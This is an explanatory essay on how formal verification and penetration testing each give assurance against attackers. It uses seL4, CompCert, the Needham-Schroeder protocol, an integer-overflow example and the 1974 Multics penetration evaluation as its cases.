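# Formal Verification and Penetration Testing as Assurance Against Attackers

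## What assurance against an attacker means

Security assurance is the evidence that gives people grounds for confidence that a computer system will withstand attack. One of the definitions in the *Security Assurance* glossary entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is "grounds for justified confidence" that a security or privacy claim holds or will hold. Assurance is therefore distinct from security itself. If a program has no faults but nobody has checked it, it is secure, but its owner has no assurance. An owner can also have many favourable test reports for a system that a moderately skilled intruder could break into in an afternoon.

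Engineers get such grounds in two main ways. In formal verification, they use logic to prove that a program satisfies a written statement of what it must do. In penetration testing, skilled people try to break into the system, with the owner's permission, to see how far they can get. Both methods also help against ordinary faults, but someone who is deliberately looking for faults places greater demands on them.

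### Accidents and adversaries

One of NIST's older definitions of assurance lists protection against unintentional errors and resistance to intentional penetration as separate requirements. They are separate because accidents such as disk failures, typing mistakes and memory bits flipped by stray particles happen at rates that engineers can measure or estimate. If a failure requires a one-in-a-billion coincidence, most owners can accept it.

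NIST's glossary defines an adversary as any person, group, organisation or government that conducts harmful activities or intends to. The important point for assurance is that an adversary looks for inputs or conditions that make a system fail, and then uses them. How often a bad input turns up by chance is therefore a poor guide to how soon an adversary will supply it.

*Programming Satan's Computer*, by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham, is the classic statement of the difference between reliability and security. It compares ordinary reliability work to programming Murphy's computer, on which whatever can go wrong sometimes does. A network under an enemy's control is Satan's computer, which gives the most damaging wrong answers at the worst moment. One of the paper's examples is a fraud against a large British bank. The bank wanted its cash machines to work overnight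 while the mainframes were busy, so it encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip, where the machine could check it offline. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine replaced the account number on his own card with someone else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the victim's money.

Random damage to a card would almost never do this, because it would have to turn one valid account number into another and leave the encrypted PIN intact. The thief did it at will and then taught other thieves, and the fraud led to at least two criminal trials before the bank moved to fully online processing. Schneier described this kind of repetition in the 2001 foreword to *Security Engineering*, where he wrote of an adversary who makes things fail in the worst possible way "again and again".

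Flaws can be hard to find even in a small system. Anderson and Needham wrote about cryptographic protocols, which are exchanges of perhaps two to five messages that computers use to establish who they are talking to. A serious flaw in one well-known protocol went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in another for seventeen.

### Threat models

Whether the seventeen-year flaw was a flaw at all depends on what one assumes about the attacker. A threat model is a statement of what the adversary can see, do and spend, and of what the defender must protect. The protocol in question is the public-key protocol that Needham himself designed with Michael Schroeder in 1978. Leaving aside how the parties obtain each other's keys, it works like this:

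1. Alice sends Bob a fresh random number and her name, encrypted so that only Bob can read them.
2. Bob sends back Alice's number with a random number of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them.
3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob. Since only Alice could have read it, Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice.

Gavin Lowe found the attack in 1995. It begins when Alice opens a session with Charlie, a legitimate but dishonest user. Charlie decrypts her first message, re-encrypts it for Bob and sends it on. Charlie cannot read Bob's reply, so he forwards it to Alice. She thinks the reply is Charlie's, decrypts it and sends Bob's number back encrypted for Charlie. Charlie can then use the number to convince Bob that he is Alice. The fix is to include names in the messages, so that Alice can see that the reply came from Bob.

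Needham and Schroeder assumed an intruder who could alter, copy, replay and forge anything on the network. But as Paulson (2022) points out in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, their intruder was not a registered user, and they had set out to serve parties who chose to communicate securely with one another. Lowe's attack on their three-message protocol cannot happen under those assumptions. It becomes possible under the stronger threat model that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published five years after the protocol, in which the enemy may also be a user.

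A claim that a system is "secure" is incomplete until someone names the adversary. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, a paper on the fine print of security proofs, list three things the word could mean: that the system withstands the attacks people actually make on it over some period, that it withstands all possible attacks, or that it withstands every attack open to an adversary with specified computing power and ability to observe the system. A proof can support only the third meaning, though they suspect that non-experts take "proved secure" to mean the second.

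### Proofs, attacks and fuzzing

Formal verification means proving by logic that a program, or a mathematical model of it, satisfies its specification, a precise statement of what the software must do. Proofs about real software are long and tedious, and people make mistakes in them, so verification engineers often use a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean that checks every step. A proof that passes is called machine-checked. The seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler are the best-known examples of formally verified software.

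Every such proof stops somewhere. The verified boundary is the line between what the proof covers and what its users trust without proof. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, which usually includes the processor, often the compiler, and always the proof checker and the specification. (NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry is narrower and takes in only the hardware, firmware and software that enforce a security policy. For proofs the wider sense is more useful, because a mistaken specification can void a guarantee as thoroughly as a faulty chip.)

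No amount of proof can also establish that a particular machine in a particular building will resist attack. Murray and van Oorschot stress that this claim is empirical, while a proof is a deduction about a model. A sound theorem remains true after a successful break-in. The break-in means either that the machine or the attacker did something the model left out, or that the theorem never ruled out the break-in.

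Penetration testing examines the real system rather than a model of it, which is its main attraction. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines it as a method for gaining assurance by trying to breach some or all of a system's security with the tools and techniques an adversary might use. Its limits are practical. *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, US federal guidance published by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes such tests as a way to determine how well a system resists adversaries "within specified constraints" of time, resources and skills, and a real attacker may have more of all three.

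Fuzzing automates part of the attacker's work. A fuzzer feeds a program a large number of generated inputs, including kinds that its designers did not expect, and watches for signs of a bug. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) uses the term "bug oracle" for the program that judges whether a run violated the security policy. Early fuzzers detected only crashes. A fuzzer may build its inputs from a grammar of well-formed messages, or it may alter existing inputs, either at random or by rules of thumb. According to the *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021), unguided fuzzing tends to explore a program only shallowly, and modern fuzzers go deeper by tracking which paths through the code they have already taken and steering towards new ones. The guidelines recommend fuzzing before release in particular, since attackers can run the same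 tools afterwards.

### A length field

An example shows how differently these methods treat the same fault. Suppose a program receives messages whose first four bytes give the length *n* of the data that follows. The program needs room for the data plus 24 bytes of its own, so it computes *n* + 24, reserves that many bytes of memory and copies the data in.

A four-byte (32-bit) field can hold any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295. If the program also stores the sum in 32 bits, a sum above that limit starts again from zero, like the mileage counter of an old car. If *n* is 4,294,967,290, the true sum is 4,294,967,314, but the stored sum is 18. The program reserves 18 bytes and then copies in whatever the sender supplies, and anything past the 18th byte overwrites adjacent memory. Attackers have long used such overwrites to take control of programs.

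The sum wraps for exactly 24 values of *n*, those from 4,294,967,272 upwards, out of about 4.3 billion. A tester who picks *n* at random hits one of them with probability 24/2³², or roughly 5.6 in a billion. The chance that a million random tests hit at least one is

1 − (1 − 24/2³²)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.0056,

or about 0.6%. For an even chance the tester would need some 124 million tests. If lengths really did arrive at random, the owner of a lightly used system might never see the fault. An attacker who reads the code sees an addition with no check in front of it, works out the range in a minute, and needs one message. The same message will work again tomorrow, and on every other machine that runs the program.

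Blind random testing is the weakest form of testing, though, and the whole method shouldn't be judged by it. Experienced testers know that faults cluster at the extremes, so they would try the largest possible length early on, as many fuzzers do. That length is one of the 24 bad values, so they would find the fault. If the bad values lay somewhere arbitrary in the middle of the range, this habit would not help, although a fuzzer that analyses the program's branches might still find one.

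To verify the program, an engineer first specifies that, for every *n* from 0 to 4,294,967,295, the program either rejects the message or reserves at least *n* + 24 bytes, where + means ordinary addition without wrapping. An attempt to prove this of the original program fails because the proof requires *n* + 24 to fit in 32 bits, and nothing in the code ensures that. The programmer therefore adds a line that rejects any length above 4,294,967,271, and the proof then succeeds in two cases. If *n* is above the limit, the program rejects the message. Otherwise, *n* + 24 is at most 4,294,967,295, so the sum fits and the stored value is correct. These two cases cover all 4.3 billion values, so nobody has to guess which ones would cause a failure.

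The proof's guarantees hold as long as the machine behaves as the proof assumes. The processor must add correctly, the compiler must translate the new check faithfully, and the memory manager must allocate as many bytes as the program requests. The proof also doesn't cover anything the specification omits. For example, an attacker can still exhaust the machine's memory by repeatedly announcing a length just under the limit.

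### Presence and absence

A failed test shows that a fault exists, while a passed test gives evidence only about the input the tester tried. A proof shows that no fault of the specified kind exists for any input in a stated set. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes verification as making "forall" claims and testing as making "exists" claims.

The best-known version of this point comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who argued in the lecture *On the reliability of programs* that one can use program testing "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". People usually quote the remark without the calculation behind it. Dijkstra's university had a computer that multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers, so there were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. At the machine's speed of 2¹⁴ a second, trying each of them once would have taken about 30,000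 years. Any feasible test would therefore sample a negligible fraction of the cases, and could miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra proposed to stop treating the multiplier as a black box. Someone who studies its internal structure may be able to show that if certain cases work, all the others must work as well. In *The Humble Programmer*, the 1972 Turing Award lecture, Dijkstra called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing the absence of bugs and wanted programmers to develop each program together with its proof.

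Dijkstra's "never" is too strong if taken literally, and he knew it, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. A function with finitely many possible inputs can be tested on all of them. A computer today could run the length field calculation on all 4.3 billion values in well under an hour, and the result would be as complete as the proof. Even Dijkstra's multiplier could now be tested exhaustively in about seven months, at a billion multiplications a second. But a second 32-bit field that interacts with the first raises the count to 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take nearly 600 years at that speed, and most programs take inputs far longer than eight bytes. Faster machines have made exhaustive testing possible for more functions, but not for software of ordinary size.

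Testing has one advantage over verification, which is that its findings are easier to check. Keles observes that anyone can run the input from a bug report and watch the program fail, whereas assessing a claim of verification means asking whether the definitions capture what matters, whether the model fits the machine and whether the prover is sound. Keles would like people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved of it. Murray and van Oorschot argue that fuzzing also gives a conditional guarantee, which holds only if the software in use never reaches a state that it did not reach during fuzzing. They think this condition will almost certainly fail for any non-trivial program, though they admit that this is intuition. Whether the assumptions behind a given proof will hold seems to them a different kind of problem, and one that people who speak of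 proofs as guarantees seldom examine.

The risk in relying on a proof is that the attacker will do something its model leaves out, and with tests it is that the attacker will find something the testers missed. Which kind of evidence should we rely on more when someone is trying to break the system?

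## The case for proof and what was proved about seL4 and CompCert

People who verify software answer that question by counting faults. An attacker needs to find only one, so the defender has to remove them all. Heiser (2026), one of the creators of the seL4 kernel, gives figures for operating systems in the article *seL4*. Mainstream systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and an old rule of thumb is that every thousand lines contain one to three bugs. Even if programmers have become more careful since then, such a system contains thousands of faults. If it has 10,000, a hundred remain even after testers find 99% of them.

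Not all of the hundred flaws would let an intruder in, and finding a usable one takes time and skill, so the argument is weaker when the attacker is casual than when the attacker is patient. It is strongest for the kernel, the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode with unlimited access to the hardware. Nothing beneath the kernel can contain its mistakes. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, who verified seL4, warn in an earlier paper, also called *seL4*, that "every single bug can potentially cause arbitrary damage".

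They illustrate the limits of testing with one line of C:

`if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;`

A tester who runs it with x = 4 and y = 2, then with x = 8 and y = 16, has executed every line and taken both branches, which is full coverage by the usual measures. But the program divides by zero if x = −1 and y = 0, and again if x = 0 and y = −1. The paper counts these as the two remaining bugs and says any human tester would find them. There are two more. If x is −2,147,483,648, the lowest 32-bit integer, and y is −1, the quotient is one more than the highest 32-bit integer. The C standard leaves the result undefined, and on an ordinary PC the program usually crashes. Swapping the two values has the same effect. Anyone trying to prove the line safe would find all four cases, because they would have to show for each division that the divisor is not zero and that the quotient fits in 32 bits.

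### What a microkernel does

In a conventional kernel such as Linux, file systems, network protocols and device drivers all run in privileged mode. A microkernel keeps only the functions that need that mode and leaves the rest to ordinary programs, which it isolates from one another. According to Heiser, this makes a microkernel about a thousand times smaller. seL4 provides threads, separate address spaces (each program's own view of memory), a way for programs to call one another, and basic handling of hardware interrupts. It has no file system or networking, and its only device driver is for a timer.

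Programs on seL4 access objects through capabilities. A capability is a token that identifies one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, and grants certain rights to it. A program with no capability for a page cannot read or write that page. An attacker who takes over a network driver therefore gets the driver's access but should not be able to reach the rest of the system.

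That isolation depends on the kernel being correct, which a small size doesn't guarantee. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, which are commercial microkernel systems. But proving a small kernel correct is at least feasible. When the team finished its first proof in 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, the low-level instructions programmers use where C cannot control the hardware directly.

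### From specification to machine code

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described that proof in the first of the papers titled *seL4*. The proof connects three descriptions of the same kernel, and later work added a fourth. The descriptions differ, for example, in how they treat the scheduler, which decides which thread runs next.

1. The abstract specification sets out what the kernel does in response to every call a program can make, but not how. Its scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread.
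2. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. Engineers wrote a working prototype in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translated it into the logic of the proof assistant Isabelle. At this level the scheduler searches a set of queues, from the highest priority to the lowest, for a thread that can run.
3. The C code is a version that programmers rewrote by hand for speed. The queues are now linked lists in memory, which the code updates through pointers.
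4. The binary is the machine code that the compiler produces from the C, and the only one of the four that a processor runs.

The relation between one level and the next is called refinement. A detailed description refines a more abstract one if everything the detailed system can do is something the abstract one allows. To prove this, the team treated each level as a machine that moves from state to state. Let R be a relation that links each state *s* of the detailed machine to the abstract states *σ* that it can represent. If the two machines start in linked states, it is enough to show that

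if R(*s*, *σ*) holds and the detailed machine can step from *s* to *s*′, then the abstract machine can step from *σ* to some *σ*′ for which R(*s*′, *σ*′) holds.

The abstract machine can then match the detailed one step for step, however long they run. The detailed scheduler, for example, must always choose a thread that the abstract scheduler could have chosen.

To show this, the provers need to know that the queue entries point to real threads and not to leftover memory. Facts like this, which hold before and after every kernel operation, are called invariants. The team proved more than 150 of them, and this was most of the work. Proving an invariant is laborious because the proof must cover every kernel operation, even those that seem unrelated to it.

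The 2009 result consists of three short theorems. The executable specification refines the abstract one, and the C code refines the executable one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

The proof applies to attackers because of how the team modelled the programs that run on the kernel. Between kernel calls, a program in the model may change any memory it can access, in any way. The theorems therefore cover every sequence of calls with every possible argument, whether the program is correct, buggy or malicious, and nobody had to list the possible attacks. The number of possible inputs has no practical limit, but the kernel has few enough operations for the provers to reason through them case by case, as with the length field.

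The translations between levels don't all need the same trust. If the tool that translated Haskell into Isabelle's logic made a mistake, the final theorem would still connect the abstract specification to the C code, because the executable specification is only an intermediate step in the proof. A mistake in translating the C code into Isabelle would be serious, because the theorem would then be about a different program. To make that translation manageable, the programmers used a restricted form of C, without `goto` statements or calls through function pointers.

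*Closing the gap* (2013), a blog post from the project by microkerneldude, acknowledges that the 2009 proof left the compiler as a weak point. The C standard is ambiguous in places, so a compiler might interpret the code differently from the proof, and compilers also have bugs. The team closed this gap with translation validation, in which a separate set of tools proves that the compiled binary behaves as the C proof assumes. This removes the need to trust GCC, the project's compiler, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) covers the whole chain, from security properties down to the binary. The last link is somewhat weaker than the others because it works only with certain compiler settings and relies partly on the automated provers Z3 and SONOLAR, which by the project's own account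 offer less assurance than Isabelle.

### What correctness rules out

Functional correctness means that the kernel's code does what the specification describes and nothing else. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, several of the standard attacks on kernels become impossible:

- In a code injection attack, the attacker gets the kernel to run code of the attacker's own. The specification describes everything the kernel does, and running foreign code is not part of it.
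- A buffer overflow is the kind of fault in the length field example. The team proved that every array access in the kernel stays within bounds.
- A null pointer is one that points to no valid object. If a kernel uses one by mistake, a local user can sometimes exploit the mistake to run code with the kernel's privileges. The team had to prove for every pointer the kernel uses that it is not null.

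The team also proved that arithmetic in the kernel never overflows in a way C leaves undefined, that every kernel call finishes, and that malformed arguments produce an error message rather than a crash. These proofs cover only the kernel. An application running on seL4 can still have a buffer overflow, and an attacker who exploits it gains whatever capabilities that application holds.

### Integrity, confidentiality and the word "secure"

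A kernel can match its specification exactly and still be insecure if the specification is bad. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues concede the cynic's point that their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is much easier to get right, because it is a third of the length of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and it uses simple objects such as sets and lists instead of pointers. This is a reason to expect fewer mistakes, but it doesn't show that there are none. The team later proved that the specification has particular security properties, which the C code inherits through refinement.

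One of these properties is integrity, which means that no program can change data without permission. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* treats it as an upper limit on what the kernel will let a program write, and pairs it with authority confinement, an upper limit on how permissions may change. Without the second limit, an attacker might use a series of individually legal calls to build up rights that nobody meant to grant.

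Confidentiality means that no program can read data without permission or infer it indirectly. The seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel and its proofs, says the guarantee against indirect inference covers inference through storage inside the kernel but not through timing.

Confidentiality is also harder to carry down to the code, because it is a claim about pairs of runs. If two runs differ only in a secret, an outsider should see no difference between them. Ordinary refinement does not preserve such claims. For example, the abstract scheduler may pick any runnable thread, so a kernel that let one bit of a secret key decide which of two threads ran first would still be a valid refinement, even though anyone who could see the order would learn the bit. A proof of confidentiality therefore also has to rule out such choices.

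Both properties depend on how the builder sets up the system. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, integrity holds only if the builder has not given the isolated components write access to each other. Confidentiality holds between the separate time-sharing domains that the builder defines, not between every pair of threads. The page also lists a proof of availability, meaning that one application cannot interfere with another's access to resources.

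Klein, Andronick and colleagues warned early on that their correctness proof "does not mean that seL4 is secure for any purpose". They wrote that "secure" would first need a formal definition, which depends on the application, and that security depends on the whole system, including the people in it. The integrity and confidentiality proofs supplied two such definitions, but they do not cover an administrator who gives the wrong program a capability, or an employee who reads a secret off a screen.

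### What the proof found

The 2009 seL4 team counted the defects it found, which allows a rare comparison of proof with ordinary use. By the time the team began the C proof in earnest, students had used the kernel in several internal projects and engineers were porting it to x86 processors. This work had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144.

Most of the 144 defects were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places the programmers forgot to update after a change. For example, the interrupt controller on Arm processors returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the code checked for that value, but one place checked for zero. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues report that many of the defects, though simple, could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

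The proof linking the two specifications had already exposed the design-level faults. It led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half of them fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design, such as missing checks on user-supplied input. The other half only made the proof easier. Such extra work is normal with this method, since a failed proof doesn't mean that the program is wrong. It may mean only that the tool could not decide, as Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) explain in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems (Extended Version)*. Verification engineers then adjust the program, the specification or the proof and try again.

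The comparison of 144 faults to 16 overstates the advantage of proof. The 16 came from people using and porting the kernel, not attacking it, and a skilled attacker or a good fuzzer would surely have found more. The code was also young, and its defect rate of about 18 per thousand lines was well above Heiser's rule of thumb, as one would expect before release. But the count supports the premise of the one-fault argument. Expert programmers wrote a small kernel from a detailed and already verified design, other people used it for real projects, and it still had at least 144 faults.

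### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems apply to a real machine:

- The assembly code is correct. There are about 340 lines of it on Arm and a similar amount on other processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware.
- The boot code is correct. These 1,200 or so lines bring the kernel into the consistent starting state from which the proof begins.
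- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and its owner runs it within its operating limits.
- The kernel manages the caches and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) correctly. Caches hold copies of recently used memory, and the TLB holds recent translations of memory addresses. The proof leaves both out and assumes that managing them does not affect how the kernel behaves.
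- No device misuses direct memory access (DMA), which lets hardware such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. A driver that controls such a device could use it to overwrite the kernel, so the driver needs a proof of its own.
- For confidentiality only, the model includes every channel through which information can flow. The Foundation says outright that this is false, because the model has no timing channels.

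Virtual memory, the mechanism that separates programs from each other, is partly proved and partly assumed. The team verified how the kernel uses it to protect itself and other programs. But virtual memory also affects how the kernel reads its own memory, and there the team had to work out by hand which conditions to check. Isabelle would not have flagged a missing one. On processors without a binary proof, users must also assume that the compiler is correct. On every processor, they must assume that Isabelle's logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked this proof correctly, though the Foundation considers the other assumptions much more likely to cause trouble.

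Klein, Andronick and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker should look among the proof's assumptions. They say the proof takes 7,500 lines of C out of consideration, so human reviewers can concentrate on about 1,500 lines of assembly and boot code. This makes the remaining task sound smaller than it is, because the proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly, and a modern processor is far more complicated than seL4.

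Code that the proof assumes is correct can contain bugs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a bug in cache maintenance that let a program with enough authority crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors. It affected verified versions too, because the proof assumes that cache maintenance works correctly.

### Which versions of seL4 have which proofs

The theorems apply only to particular combinations of processor, board and build options. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists most of these combinations, and later announcements cover the rest. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) reported the binary proof for 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced in 2026 that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm was complete.

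| Configuration | C code matches the specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches the C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes, except the fast path | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | no |
| 32-bit Arm, three other boards | yes | no | no |
| 64-bit x86 | yes, except the fast path | no | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS | yes, since 2026 | no | no |
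| 64-bit Arm with MCS | in progress | no | no |
| Several processor cores | in progress | no | no |

The fast path is a route through the kernel optimised for its most frequent operations. MCS (mixed-criticality systems) is an extension that lets urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor and strictly limits how much time each can take.

The last row matters most to many buyers, because nearly every current phone, laptop and server has several cores and the existing proofs cover a kernel running on only one. No correctness theorem covers a single seL4 kernel running across all the cores of an x86 server. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules proofs of a multicore "multikernel" design for the third quarter of 2028.

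### The CompCert theorem

The seL4 team checked the compiler's output. The computer scientist Xavier Leroy instead proved the CompCert compiler correct, so that nobody has to check its output program by program. Both approaches guard against compiler errors, which can go unnoticed and make a compiled program behave in ways that a proof about its source code ruled out. The CompCert manual quotes a study in which Eide and Regehr tested thirteen production-quality C compilers and found that every one sometimes generated wrong code for a certain type of variable.

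Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, begins by defining a program's observable behaviour. It consists of the input and output operations the program performs, together with how the run turns out: the program finishes, runs for ever or "goes wrong". Going wrong means doing something that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem is then

for all *S*, *C* and *B* ∉ Wrong: if Comp(*S*) = OK(*C*) and *S* ⇓ *B*, then *C* ⇓ *B*.

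Here *S* is the source program, *C* is the compiled code, and *S* ⇓ *B* means that *S* runs with behaviour *B*. In words, if the compiler accepts a program and that program never does anything undefined, the compiled code behaves just as the source does.

This version assumes that a program has only one possible behaviour for given inputs. C sometimes lets the compiler choose, for instance, which part of an expression to calculate first, so the current theorem is only that the compiled code improves on one of the behaviours the source allows. "Improves" covers cases where the compiler removes an error. If a program divides by zero and never uses the result, the compiler may remove the division and with it the error.

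CompCert's proof is layered like seL4's. The compiler translates a program in 15 passes through eight intermediate languages. Each pass has its own proof, and together these proofs give the theorem for the whole compiler. Any property of observable behaviour that someone has proved of a source program therefore also holds for the compiled program.

The guarantee does not require the compiler to succeed. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified, though useless. According to the manual, the proof covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including all the optimisations, but not preprocessing of the source text, assembling or linking.

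Running time and memory use are not part of observable behaviour either. Cryptographers often write code that takes the same time whatever the secret key is, so that nobody can learn the key by timing the code. The CompCert theorem alone does not guarantee that the compiled code keeps that property.

For security, the most important limit of CompCert's theorem is its condition about undefined behaviour. In the length field program without its check, any of the 24 bad lengths causes a write past the end of the reserved memory. This is undefined in C, so the theorem does not cover what the program does from that point on. Even a flawless compiler would not remove the vulnerability, because the fault is in the source code.

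For this reason, some compiler writers add defences for programs that may have such faults. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) describes a variant of CompCert with two such defences. One places a known value, called a canary, in memory so that the program can detect an overflow that overwrites it. The other adds a cryptographic check to each function's return address, which makes it harder for an attacker to redirect the program. The variant's proofs show that the new passes preserve the behaviour of correct programs, but not that the source programs are free of overflows, which someone has to prove separately for each program.

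## The case for testing by attack

seL4 cannot stop an administrator from giving the wrong program a capability, and CompCert will accurately compile a program whose design is bad. People who test systems by attacking them start from gaps like these. An intruder attacks a particular installation, with the settings its administrators chose, the hardware they bought, the software their suppliers sent them and the staff who run it. Testers attack the same installation, so they can find a weakness in any of these parts, even one that nobody had thought to list as an assumption.

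Faults can also enter between a proved design and the program people run. Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of the same data in agreement on several computers, has a machine-checked proof. Antithesis, which sells a testing platform, ran several implementations of Raft on a simulated network that kept failing. Lim, a technical writer there, reports that the company found bugs in every one. In HashiCorp Raft, a widely used version, the programmers had sped up the handling of "heartbeats", the messages that show a leader is still active. Raft assumes that a computer finishes handling one message before it starts on the next, and the shortcut broke that assumption. In one run, two computers won the same election. The proof still holds because it concerns the protocol and not HashiCorp's code.

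Testers also say that they need no specification, which is nearly true, since they need only some idea of what counts as failure. Nobody has to describe a bank's network in logic before a tester can show that strangers' accounts are readable. Antithesis checked one main rule, that all copies must match after the same number of commands, and that rule is a small specification. A one-sentence specification can be enough for testing, while a proof of functional correctness needs a description of everything the program does.

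### How a penetration test runs

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115; Souppaya, Scarfone et al., 2008) is the standard American guide. It divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting.

During planning, before any testing begins, the testers and the owner agree on goals, timing and which systems are off limits, and the owner authorises the work in writing. Rolling Thunder Security's *NIST SP 800-115*, a summary of the guide, calls this the most important phase because mistakes made here affect all the later ones. In the discovery phase, or reconnaissance, the testers gather information about the target by searching public sources, then probing the network to see which machines respond and what software they run.

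Some of that software will have published weaknesses, which a scanning program can spot. To find unpublished ones, testers can use the flaw hypothesis method. The System Development Corporation, an American software company, worked it out while attacking its clients' computers, and Richard Linde described it in *Operating System Penetration* (1975). It has four steps:

1. The testers study how the system controls access, using manuals, source code and the history of attacks on similar systems.
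2. They write down places where the controls might fail. They might guess, for instance, that a program checks a value and later reads it again, after the user has had a chance to change it.
3. They try to confirm each guess, by reading the code or by attacking.
4. When a guess proves right, they look for the same mistake elsewhere, since a programmer who forgot a check once has probably forgotten it again.

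The method doesn't require experienced testers. *Michigan terminal system* describes a project in which students with no formal experience of penetration techniques used it against a university operating system. They wrote up every suspected flaw, confirmed or not, to keep a record of the areas they had checked.

In the attack phase, the testers exploit the weaknesses they have found. A first success often gives them only an ordinary user's rights, so they return to the discovery phase with their new access and look for a way to gain more. The final report describes each weakness, how the testers used it and how the owner might fix it. The owner's engineers can then repeat the steps to confirm the weakness and to check that their repair works.

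### The Multics evaluation

Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood (1974), in *Security Test and Evaluation Tools*, called the techniques of their day "quite primitive", because testers mostly looked for weaknesses by reading source code. That same year, two US Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, published a report showing how much such techniques could achieve against Multics, a time-sharing system whose designers had made security a main goal from the start. The Air Force wanted to use Multics at the Pentagon for secret and top secret work at once. It had offered to pay for improvements, but the manufacturer, Honeywell, replied that the system was already secure enough. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), which reprints the report, Karger and Schell recall that they carried out the evaluation to show otherwise.

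The testers worked on the test less than half-time and aimed to find one weakness each in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They rehearsed their attacks on an Air Force machine in Rome, New York, then carried them out on the one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), trying to escape notice as a spy would.

For the hardware, they wrote a program that tested the protection circuits once a minute. It ran for 1,100 hours over a year, and no component failed. But while experimenting with the program, they noticed that one instruction, in a particular arrangement of code, skipped the check on whether the user was allowed to read or write the memory. Honeywell told them informally that engineers had introduced the error when they modified the MIT machine, then made the same change at every other site. This is probably the best example of the testers' main argument,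 because a proof about the original design would have remained true while every modified machine was open to attack.

One of the software attacks fits the guess in step 2 above. Ordinary programs could ask the supervisor, the privileged core of Multics, to write a result at an address they supplied. The supervisor followed the address once to check that the program was allowed to write there, and again to write the result. Karger and Schell supplied a kind of address that advanced to a new location each time it was followed, so the supervisor checked memory the program could use but then wrote to memory reserved for itself.

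With this access, the testers changed the name the system used to identify them, so they could pass as any user, including the security officer. They copied the password file and reset the dates that would have shown which files they had altered. When an early attempt crashed the system, the maintenance staff blamed a disk error.

Karger and Schell estimate that all this took 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. Finding the weaknesses took only 73 of those hours, including 60 for the hardware fault. They identified each of the three software flaws in an hour or less. The figures exclude the time they spent writing the hardware tester and breaking the password cipher. Both men had also worked on Multics at MIT, though they point out that any user there could read the source code. They estimate that the work required the skill of a recent graduate with nine months' experience programming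 Multics.

They also showed that a break-in can convince people before they understand how it was done. In September 1973 they made an unauthorised message appear on the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix. Honeywell had little reason to doubt the break-in, although it didn't identify the cause until March 1974.

Their last demonstration concerned the supply chain. They planted a harmless trap door in the development system for the next Multics machine. An attacker could have turned this hidden change into a secret way in. Honeywell then delivered the trap door to the Pentagon with the rest of the software. The 1974 report hinted that it existed, but nobody found it until about a year later, when auditors at a General Motors site noticed an odd error code.

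Karger and Schell wanted Honeywell to rebuild Multics around a security kernel small enough to prove correct, rather than test the existing system further.

### Tests of American weapon systems

Two unusually well-prepared people carried out the Multics evaluation, and they tested only one system. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, provides much broader evidence. In 2018 it reviewed tests that military teams had carried out on weapon systems in the later stages of development. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* found that nearly every major programme tested between 2012 and 2017 had weaknesses that could defeat the weapon's mission.

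A two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams found working passwords on the internet because nobody had changed the defaults when installing commercial software. One system correctly limited what each kind of user could do but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password in them.

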